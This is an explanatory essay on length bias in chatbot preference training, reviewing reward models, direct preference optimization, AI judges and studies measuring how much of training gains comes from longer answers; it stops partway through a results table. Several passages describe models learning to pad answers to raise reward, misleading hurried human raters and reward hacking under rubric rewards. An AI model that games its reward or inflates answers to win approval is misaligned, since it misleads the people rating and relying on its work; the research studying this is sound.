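# Whether Longer Chatbot Answers Are Better or Only Judged Better

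## What would it mean for a longer answer to be better?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from comparisons. People, or models standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same question, and developers train the chatbot towards the kind of answer that wins. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that this training tends to make answers longer. Longer answers also tend to win comparisons. Researchers call it length bias when length itself raises an answer's rating while the content stays the same.

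Raters who prefer long answers are not necessarily biased. A longer answer may be better because it covers things a short one leaves out, or it may make the same points in more words, in which case a rater who picks it has mistaken padding for quality. Even Singhal and colleagues, who are critical of the trend towards length, concede that training for length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative.

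### How a chatbot learns from preferences

Preference optimization is the general name for training on such comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe a three-step version that they used at OpenAI to train models to summarize Reddit posts. First, they showed paid labellers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then trained a reward model on the choices. This is a language model that outputs a number for each summary, adjusted until the summary the labeller chose tends to get the higher number. Finally, they trained the summarizer by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model kept the summaries close to the kind of text the reward model had learned from.

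The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\right)}$$

The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The formula doesn't specify what produces the gap. Even if labellers choose long answers purely for their content, a reward model can reproduce those choices by tracking content, length, or a mixture of the two, and length is much easier to detect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat this as a basic limit of the data, because many reward functions explain the same set of preferences and collecting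 more preferences does not necessarily narrow them down.

Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, a high reward with a penalty for drifting, and showed that any model which meets it best carries an implied reward of its own:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

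Here $\pi$ is the trained model's probability of writing the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely. The last term cancels when both answers respond to the same question, so developers can put the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and raise the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training. But the method doesn't change the labels, so if the chosen answers are longer, a model can learn that pattern with or without a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite reports of wordy models from both methods.

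Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge instead, which is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. In AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, the model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer 805 instructions. For each pair of answers, a version of GPT-4 estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

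### Better answers and better-looking answers

True quality is how well an answer serves the person who asked, as careful checking or later use would show. Measuring this millions of times is impractical, so Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. The first is the true reward, which experts without a time limit would come closest to measuring. The second is the ratings that individual people give under time pressure. The third is the score used in training, which usually comes from a reward model that imitates those ratings.

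Wen and colleagues list wordiness among the features that lead hurried raters to approve a flawed answer. A reward model fitted to such ratings will score wordy answers somewhat higher, and since training optimizes only that score, a chatbot trained on it will learn to write more. Its human ratings will rise along with its score, because the raters have the same bias that the reward model learned from them. The true quality of its answers may not improve, and a developer who checks the score against fresh human ratings will see nothing wrong.

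Their own experiment found a similar gap between approval and correctness, though the likely cause was persuasive argument rather than length. After a chatbot was trained with a reward model built from public votes, evaluators who had three minutes per question approved its answers to reading-comprehension questions 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more often correct.

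Whether a longer answer is better depends on whether the extra text adds completeness or padding. Completeness is the share of the correct, relevant points the asker needs that the answer contains. Padding is added text that gives the asker no new correct and relevant information. Even a true statement is padding if the asker has no use for it, so showing that long answers contain more information does little to show that they are better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the success of long answers to their greater "information mass", a statistical measure of how much information a text contains. But in the paper's own case study, a GPT-4 judge chose a redundant answer to a simple question because of its greater information mass, even though the answer was worse.

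### Three ways for long answers to win

The innocent route is added content. More words make room for more of what the asker needs, raters notice, and the rating is right.

A rater who cannot check an answer may also take its length as evidence of effort or thorough coverage. This resembles the effort heuristic, people's tendency to value a thing more if they think it took long to make, especially when they lack the expertise to assess it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in an experiment where 179 participants estimated the chance that a chatbot's answer to a quiz question was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with no reasoning. Longer explanations made people more confident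 but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The study measured confidence rather than preference, and the long explanations contained extra reasoning, so it isn't a pure test of padding.

Length and ratings may also rise together without either affecting the other, because a stronger model may write more and also get more right. Changing an answer's length would then not change its rating. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of confusion badly distorts estimates of what reward models respond to. Long answers may differ from short ones in many other ways, so comparing their average scores doesn't isolate the effect of length. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change only one attribute. Since the rewriter also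 fixed things like typos, they had it rewrite each rewrite to reverse the change, then compared the two rewrites. Length had a much smaller effect on scores than the plain averages suggested, and they wrote that the supposed length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparison. They tested only a handful of reward models, and their result doesn't show that length affects human raters as little.

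### One question, three answers

Suppose a traveller asks which documents a visa application needs, and the consulate requires six. Answer A lists four of them in 100 words. Answer B lists all six in 250 words. Answer C is also 250 words long, but it lists the same four as A, repeats them in a summary, and recommends starting early.

B will probably beat A, but that result is nearly useless for deciding why long answers win, because B has both more content and more words. If B came from a different model, it may also be clearer or more accurate. Suppose each needed point adds $a$ to a rater's score and each extra 100 words adds $b$, whatever they contain. B's lead over A is then $2a + 1.5b$. If B wins 73% of the time, the lead is 1, which fits equally well with a rater who cares only about points ($a = 0.5$, $b = 0$) and one who cares only about length ($a = 0$, $b = 0.67$).

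Comparing C with A and B gives the missing equations. C's lead over A is $1.5b$, the effect of length alone, and B's lead over C is $2a$, the effect of content alone. This works only if someone makes both long answers from the text of A, adding two documents for B and filler for C. All three then have the same style and accuracy, which removes the common cause.

| Comparison | What differs | If content is what wins | If length is what wins |
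|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 150 words, 2 points | B wins | B wins |
| C against A | 150 words | Tie, or A wins | C wins |
| B against C | 2 points | B wins | Tie |

Real raters may well respond to both content and length. A rater with $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.33$ also prefers B to A 73% of the time, and prefers C to A and B to C about 62% of the time each. So a rater who clearly prefers B to C may still have a length bias, and one who prefers C to A may still care about content. The sum also assumes that the effects of points and words add up, which they may not, since repetition could annoy a careful reader and impress a hurried one.

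*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five AI judges released in 2024 and 2025 favoured longer answers. In fifty pairs, each judge compared a base answer with an expansion about 2.8 times as long that was meant to add no facts. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12, a net difference of six pairs out of fifty. In another 25 pairs, the judges compared a full answer with a version cut to roughly 40% of its length, and every judge chose the full answer at least 88% of the time.

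Soumik takes the result on cut answers as evidence that the judges recognize completeness. That is fair for GPT-4o and Claude, since neither favoured length on the expanded pairs. The evidence is weaker for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer text would have got every cut pair (B against A) right. But even Llama's +0.44 is well below the +1 that a pure length rule would produce. Soumik's dataset has no pairs like B against C (complete against padded at equal length), which would have measured the effect of content directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the expansions, so judges might respond differently to other kinds of padding.

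Most published evidence is of the B-against-A kind, including some that looks stronger. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one GPT-4 model to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared both sets with its ordinary answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed ones 64.3%. Because the same model wrote all the answers, a difference in ability can't explain the gap, but the detailed answers presumably had more content. The instruction to be concise did ask for all the necessary information, so the short answers may have been complete and still lost, but the win rates alone don't show whether that happened.

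Dubois and colleagues estimate how much of a judge's verdict is associated with the difference in length, then compute what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. This treats length as an unwanted way for a model to affect the verdict. If B's extra words cover the two missing documents, removing credit for length also removes credit for the documents. The estimate also needs some answers of similar length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model always writes more than the baseline, nobody can accurately estimate how good its answers would be at the baseline's length.

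Whether length is a spurious signal of quality depends on what else has been measured. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if true quality does not vary with it once the question and all other measured features are held fixed. Counting the documents listed in each visa answer therefore makes length spurious, or nearly so. Without that count, length is a real but rough guide to quality, because longer answers tend to list more documents.

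### What the asker wants it for

A traveller about to send off an application needs all six documents, so B is far more useful than A. A traveller who only wants to know whether to bring a bank statement needs one line, so all three answers are too long. B lists two more documents than A and, at an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, takes 36 seconds longer to read. C takes as long to read as B but adds nothing useful to A, so it is hard to think of a purpose for which C is better than A.

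Stiennon and colleagues accept that either a shorter or a longer summary might be better, depending on how much conciseness the reader would trade for coverage. They judged a summary by how well it serves someone who cannot see the original post, and such a reader has good reason to want coverage. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) tried to keep labellers from having to make this tradeoff themselves. They had to take each summary's length as given and judge which of the two used its length better. By that rule C loses to A, because 150 of C's words add nothing. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) covers only questions for which a brief answer is ideal, where quality means the least text that is sufficient.

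Many ordinary questions have no agreed answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is often ill-defined, and proposes stating a limit in the instruction so that raters can judge the answer against it. Without a stated limit, raters have to guess what the asker wanted. They are often not the asker, so a poor choice has little effect on them. A paid rater who prefers C loses less than a minute, and one who prefers A to B won't be the person who arrives at the consulate without two of the documents.

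## How much of the gain from preference training is length?

Preference training raises a chatbot's scores and lengthens its answers, so part of the gain may be due only to length. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues tried to measure that part, using small models that are now several generations old. In one of their three experiments nearly the whole gain in reward came with longer answers, and in another about half did. Two experiments from 2026, on stronger models, found that most or all of the gain remains when researchers hold length down or adjust for it.

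### Comparing answers of similar length

Singhal and colleagues started with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, already trained to follow instructions by imitating example answers. They trained these further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared long written answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the prompts, not human judges, determined which counted as worse. The worse reply came from a prompt asking for something undesirable, such as unhelpful output.

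Training lengthened the answers and raised their reward in all three cases. To see how closely the two were connected, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average reward within each band. If training improves answers in ways unrelated to length, a 100-token answer from the trained model should score higher than a 100-token answer from the starting model. They call the average improvement within bands the non-length reward gain:

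$$\text{non-length reward gain} = \sum_b w_b \left(\bar{r}_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{r}_b$ is the average reward in band $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of the two models' combined answers that fall in that band.

For example, suppose that before training, 80 of a model's 100 answers are short and score 0 on average, while 20 are long and score 1, for an average of 0.2. After training, 20 are short and score 0.1, while 80 are long and score 1.1, for an average of 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but short and long answers each improved by only 0.1. The non-length gain is therefore 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from 60 answers being long instead of short.

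These are the real results, with lengths in tokens:

| Dataset | Average length before | Average length after | Reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than the other figures because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few length bands contained many answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the penalty for drifting tripled, which kept WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The non-length share rose to 15% on WebGPT and 57% on Stack, and fell to 19% on RLCD. The WebGPT share thus depends on the set-up, but it is low in both. The share on Stack may be high partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit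 and had little room to grow.

Even when the non-length share is low, the rest of the gain may include real improvement. If training taught a model to list all six visa documents instead of four, its answers would move into a longer band, and the calculation would attribute the improvement to length. The method also measures reward rather than true quality, so it can show that longer answers raised a model's reward but not whether they were better.

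### A reward for length alone

The same researchers then threw the reward model away and trained on a formula that ignores everything about an answer except its length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks at a target length $L$, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. On WebGPT, a 156-token answer earns 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. They also tried a cruder method with no further training, sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest.

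The comparison uses AlpacaFarm, which imitates a pool of human raters with twelve AI judges built on OpenAI models. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model on 500 questions, with average answer length in brackets. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Length-only, no drift penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
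| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |

With 500 questions, gaps of one or two points are well within chance. So a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than a rule that counts tokens. This casts doubt on those reward models, and on treating a win over the starting model as proof that a chatbot has learned what people value.

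Judges' preference for longer answers doesn't alone explain the WebGPT results, because the longest answers won less often. The length-only model wrote just 18 more tokens than the starting model and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens, 23 more than the length-only model, and won 48%. RLCD shows the same pattern, with the length-only model winning 64% at 98 tokens and the longest of eight samples winning 52% at 117. Length could explain the whole gain only on Stack, where every method ended up near 250 tokens and won about 58% of the time.

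So training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the cause is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A model rewarded for length could repeat itself, but the starting model would rarely write such text, so repetition would incur a large penalty. Writing a more descriptive answer may reach the target length with a smaller one. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew longer and won less often, as expected if this explanation is right.

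This remains a hypothesis, since they didn't count what the longer answers contained, and other explanations are possible. A model's longest answers may be the ones that ramble, which would make the longest of eight a poor choice for reasons that have little to do with length. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's output less random, which could remove some bad answers whatever the reward is.

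All of these win rates come from AI judges. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may favour longer answers, so the researchers put more weight on their other measurements. Nobody asked people whether they preferred the length-only model's answers.

### What it costs to curb length

If the extra words are useless, removing them should not make answers worse. Singhal and colleagues tested this by changing the reinforcement learning and, separately, the reward model. They compared each resulting model with the ordinarily trained one, so 50% here means that the change did no harm.

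On WebGPT, the researchers rescaled the reward by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running spread. Average length fell from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked the answers about as much as before (49%), but the reward model scored them 0.30 lower. About a hundred tokens per answer had therefore raised the reward without visibly affecting the judges' preferences. This is the strongest hint of padding in these experiments, though proving it would require checking the content.

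Elsewhere, models trained with these curbs did worse than the ordinary model, winning only 41% to 44% of comparisons on RLCD and 45% or 46% on Stack, where their answers hardly got shorter. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. Weaker training, rather than the loss of valuable words, may explain much of these losses. On RLCD, the model trained with the stronger drift penalty won only 43%, even though its answers, at 97 tokens, were slightly longer than the ordinary model's.

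The labels favor longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match 56% of the labels in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. The reward model's tendency to favor length was much stronger on WebGPT, where the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same question was 0.72, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two always rise together.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. In most of the pairs it confidently got right, the longer answer was the preferred one. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. The model seems to have learned mainly from a few easy examples in which length predicted the preferred answer, and little from most of the data.

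They then balanced the data by discarding pairs until long answers won no more often than short ones. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it learned almost nothing once length was removed as a signal. On RLCD, the correlation with length was almost as strong after balancing, at 0.62.

On Stack, by contrast, the balanced reward model kept an accuracy of 61.9%, and its scores had almost no correlation with length. A chatbot trained with it gave answers averaging 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the starting model, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained model, whose answers averaged 257. On this dataset, at least, much of the length added by ordinary training was unnecessary, and a reward model could learn something better than a preference for long answers.

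Reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen answers with every reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to score harmlessness, it gave slightly higher scores to shorter answers (a correlation of about −0.3 between score and length), and training with it didn't make answers longer. They note that a brief refusal is often harmless.

### Length in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that it lengthened WebGPT answers from 100 tokens to 164. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) looked at this more closely in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia, a small open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations collected by Anthropic and the other for the Reddit summaries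 from Stiennon and colleagues.

The preferred answers in this data were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones for the conversations and 8% longer for the summaries, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Park and colleagues traced this to the implied reward. The reward had little or no connection with length on answers from the dataset, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained model wrote itself. A developer testing for length bias on the original data would have found hardly any, because the bias appears mainly in the longer answers that training leads to.

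Their remedy starts from the usual training goal and subtracts a charge $\alpha$ for every token. Working through the same algebra as for ordinary direct preference optimization gives a new formula for the chance that the chosen answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)\right)$$

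The function $\sigma$ turns a gap in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. Only the last term is new. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the gap. This gives it a 73% chance of winning before training, so the model learns less from that pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, its chance starts at 27%, and the pair initially affects the model almost three times as strongly as the first one. In effect, the model learns more from pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer.

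Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. At the same setting of $\beta$, the correction made answers much shorter and had no statistically significant effect on win rates. The extra length of the ordinary models' answers apparently did little to raise their win rates, even though GPT-4 is known to favour long answers.

They also report a more impressive improvement of up to 20% in win rate at equal length. The ordinary models in that comparison gave short answers because a high $\beta$ had kept them close to the starting model, which also limited what else they could learn. The corrected models had a low $\beta$ and changed much more, so the gain reflects both freer training and less reward for length.

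One training run suggests that learning to write longer answers keeps a model from learning other things. On the conversation data, the ordinary model's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The corrected model's win rate kept rising through two full passes and finished higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues think that the ordinary model learned the easy feature, length, first and then failed to learn the harder ones.

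Later work on the same family of methods is less uniformly encouraging:

- *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance from answers 10% to 40% shorter, using a different correction.
- In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), the model went through repeated rounds of training, and both Park and colleagues' correction and a simple length penalty shortened answers only to a limited extent.
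- *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes length control as a trade. Answers became much shorter and more usable, at the price of some performance.

### Stronger models

The early experiments used Pythia and the first Llama, which were weak models, so they may overstate how much of a modern chatbot's gain from preference training comes from length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, under direct preference optimization, the implied rewards of weaker models follow length much more closely than those of stronger ones.

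Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this so far in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on questions from real chatbot users. Their reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was much more recent than the one Singhal and colleagues had. For each question, the chatbot wrote eight answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

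Li and colleagues compared this ordinary training with a version that multiplies each answer's reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat{R} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group. The penalty multiplies the reward, so a short answer gains little if its reward is already low. If the penalty were subtracted instead, a model could make up for a bad answer by keeping it short. For chat they set $\alpha$ to only 0.00133, so an answer of average length lost 0.13% of its reward and one twice as long lost 0.27%. A penalty this small mainly matters when two answers have nearly equal rewards, where it favours the shorter one.

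They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions on which an AI judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. They did not adjust these scores for length.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 85.8 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B | Length-rescaled | 85.9 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 |
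| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B | Length-rescaled | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of the answers, much as it had in 2023. With the rescaled version, the larger model made a slightly bigger gain while adding only seven tokens to its average answer, so the judge's higher scores didn't require more text. The simplest reading is that both versions learned the same improvements and the ordinary one added a thousand tokens that didn't raise its score. But the scores can't rule out the possibility that some of the gain from ordinary training came from length, while the rescaled version's came from other changes.

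In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a version of Qwen3-4B that had no instruction training. One used the same reward model to score answers to 5,000 chat prompts, and the other used a program to check the final answers to 5,000 maths problems. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model wrote longer answers, with a median of 970 tokens against 734 for the maths-trained model.

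The chat-trained model scored 79.4 and the maths-trained one 64.2, a lead of 15.2 points. Adjusting statistically for length and formatting reduced the lead to 14.2 points. On AlpacaEval, adjusting for length reduced the lead from 38 points to 31. By these estimates, about 80% to 95% of the advantage from preference training was not due to length. The true share would be higher if the adjustment also removed some credit for content.

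The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. With the original judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the chat-trained model led by 31 points on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length. When Yin and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge the same answers, the lead shrank to 13 points but remained clear.

Their most useful result can be measured without a judge of quality. Training on chat prompts raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems, from 71.6% to 79.2%. The reward model was never given a correct answer, and few of the training prompts involved maths. The length of the maths answers barely changed, and most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors rather than tidier formatting, so this is a real gain in quality that length can't explain. However, the starting model had more room to improve than Singhal and colleagues' models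 did, so part of the gain may be basic question-answering skill that other chatbots already have before preference training.

A better reward model can shorten answers without an explicit length penalty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter chatbot with two reward models, one that had learned only from verdicts and one that had also learned from written human critiques. The chatbot trained with the critique-based model wrote shorter answers and won an average of 52% of comparisons across four recent AI judges, compared with 39% for the other.

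But newer models still have the problem. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward learned from example answers rather than preferences. When the reward was fixed, the chatbot's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, far from the examples it was supposed to imitate. When the researchers kept updating the reward on the chatbot's latest answers, the average stayed near 648 tokens.

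Answers also grew longer in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward came from a checklist. They went from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as they satisfied more of the items that require something to be present. Items that require an answer to avoid something showed essentially no relationship with length. Some of the growth was presumably useful, since it supplied content the checklist required. But longer answers also make more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong.

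Penalizing length can also make a model worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the same Skywork reward model, but subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The model's answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

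Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another or making the answers worse. Li and colleagues' method may well avoid these problems, since it multiplies the reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty from it, as Lamparth and colleagues' does. But for their chat models they report only judges' scores and lengths, which don't show whether the shorter answers were as accurate as the long ones.

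## What is the case that longer answers are more complete?

Longer answers may win comparisons simply because they are better. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Many questions need several points.
2. Short answers leave out some of those points.
3. Preference training pushes a chatbot to add them, which takes more words.
4. Raters notice the added points and prefer the answers that contain them.

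Each premise holds in some cases. But chatbots often use far more words than they need to add the points a shorter answer leaves out, and the most detailed study of why raters reward long answers defines quality as whatever the rater prefers.

### How many points a question needs

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) presents a test of completeness built from 1,813 questions that someone wearing camera glasses might ask, such as what a dish is and how to make it. For each question, a language model drafted a checklist of what a complete answer should contain, and human annotators revised it. The average checklist has 15 items. About six are essential to a correct answer, another six would clearly improve it, and the rest are helpful background. Background may be padding to someone who only wants to cook the dish, so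 six is a safer estimate than 15 of how many points an answer needs.

The researchers chose questions that call for several paragraphs, so the checklists don't show how common such questions are. Many questions need only one point, and chatbots write too much in reply to those as well, even though the extra text doesn't make the answer more complete. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reports avoidable text even on factual questions with a single short answer. Some chatbots were nearly as brief as possible on those factual questions, but wrote far too much in response to vague messages or requests for one line of code.

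On the questions that do need several points, models omit points more often than they get them wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested, missed 29% of the checklist items and contradicted 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 39% and contradicted 3%. Gemini had also drafted the checklists and served as the judge, but the ranking was the same with Claude as judge. Some omissions came from failing to recognize the object in the photo, since Gemini's overall score rose from 59 to 74 when the question named the object. These figures show that answers leave out needed points, but the researchers didn't compare long answers with short ones to see whether longer answers include more of them.

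In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measured recall, the share of relevant reference facts that an answer covers, and precision, the share of its claims that retrieved web pages support. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o-mini made about 38 claims per answer and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 60. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), but its precision was much lower (28.6% against 38.6%). The pages neither confirmed nor contradicted most of the unsupported claims, so many may be true. The two models also differ in more than length. Still, 22 more claims are a lot to read for a gain of less than two points in recall. Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer text is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better factuality.

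Experts can be complete in far fewer words than chatbots use. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the experts' reference answers to legal research questions average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Models that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, which suggests that the correlation exists because stronger models write more, not because writing more improves accuracy. The extra length was mostly section headings, undisputed legal tests and background the question didn't require.

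### Whether training adds the missing points

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base version of Llama 2, trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which Meta had also trained on example answers and human preferences. On 434 contested yes-or-no questions, the chat version's answers were about eleven times as long and more often presented both sides. The base version's answers usually gave one side.

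Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat version had lost anything. For each of 50 open-ended questions, they drew five answers from the base model and asked GPT-4 how much of each the chat answer covered. When the chat answer left out a lot of a base answer, that base answer was usually unhelpful. In effect, the chat version combined useful points from several base answers into one, as the completeness argument predicts.

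The evidence is limited, in part because GPT-4 judged both coverage and helpfulness. The chat version had learned from example answers as well as preferences, so preference training may not explain all of its improvement. A base model is also easy to outperform. On the contested questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were less than a quarter as long as the chat version's. GPT-4 rated them lower for depth (3.1 against 4.5 out of 5) and helpfulness (4.4 against 4.8), but higher for factual accuracy (4.7 against 4.3).

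Training for coverage can even shorten answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a medical chatbot whose reward came from lists of criteria. Its answers averaged 683 tokens before training and 425 after training with human-written criteria. In the rubric experiment described earlier, by contrast, answers nearly tripled in length. One plausible reason for the difference is that the medical chatbot started with more text that met no criterion and could drop it without losing reward.

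### What raters reward

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues tried to show that length wins through content. They assume that the quality of an answer has two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $z$ is an answer to question $x$, and $e$ is the annotator that judges it, which is GPT-4 in most of their tests. $D$ is desirability, which includes correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language, and doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, which they measured with entropy, a statistic that tends to rise as a text becomes more varied. They changed one part at a time and measured the win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers. The baseline is 50%, since ordinary answers would tie with themselves.

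In one experiment, GPT-4's answer was pasted three times in a row to add length without adding information. The tripled answer won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the baseline. A judge that only preferred more words would have chosen the tripled answer, so GPT-4 does not judge by length alone. But these are crude forms of padding, especially the obvious repetition, and the results don't show how GPT-4 would treat a fluent summary or a paragraph of sensible but unneeded advice.

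Hu and colleagues varied the amount of information by asking GPT-4 for concise answers and for detailed ones. A third prompt, called Quality Enhancement, asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4 and by human raters. The length-matched columns come from a second test, in which each answer competed against one of similar length.

| GPT-4's answers | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters | GPT-4, length-matched | Human raters, length-matched |
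|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
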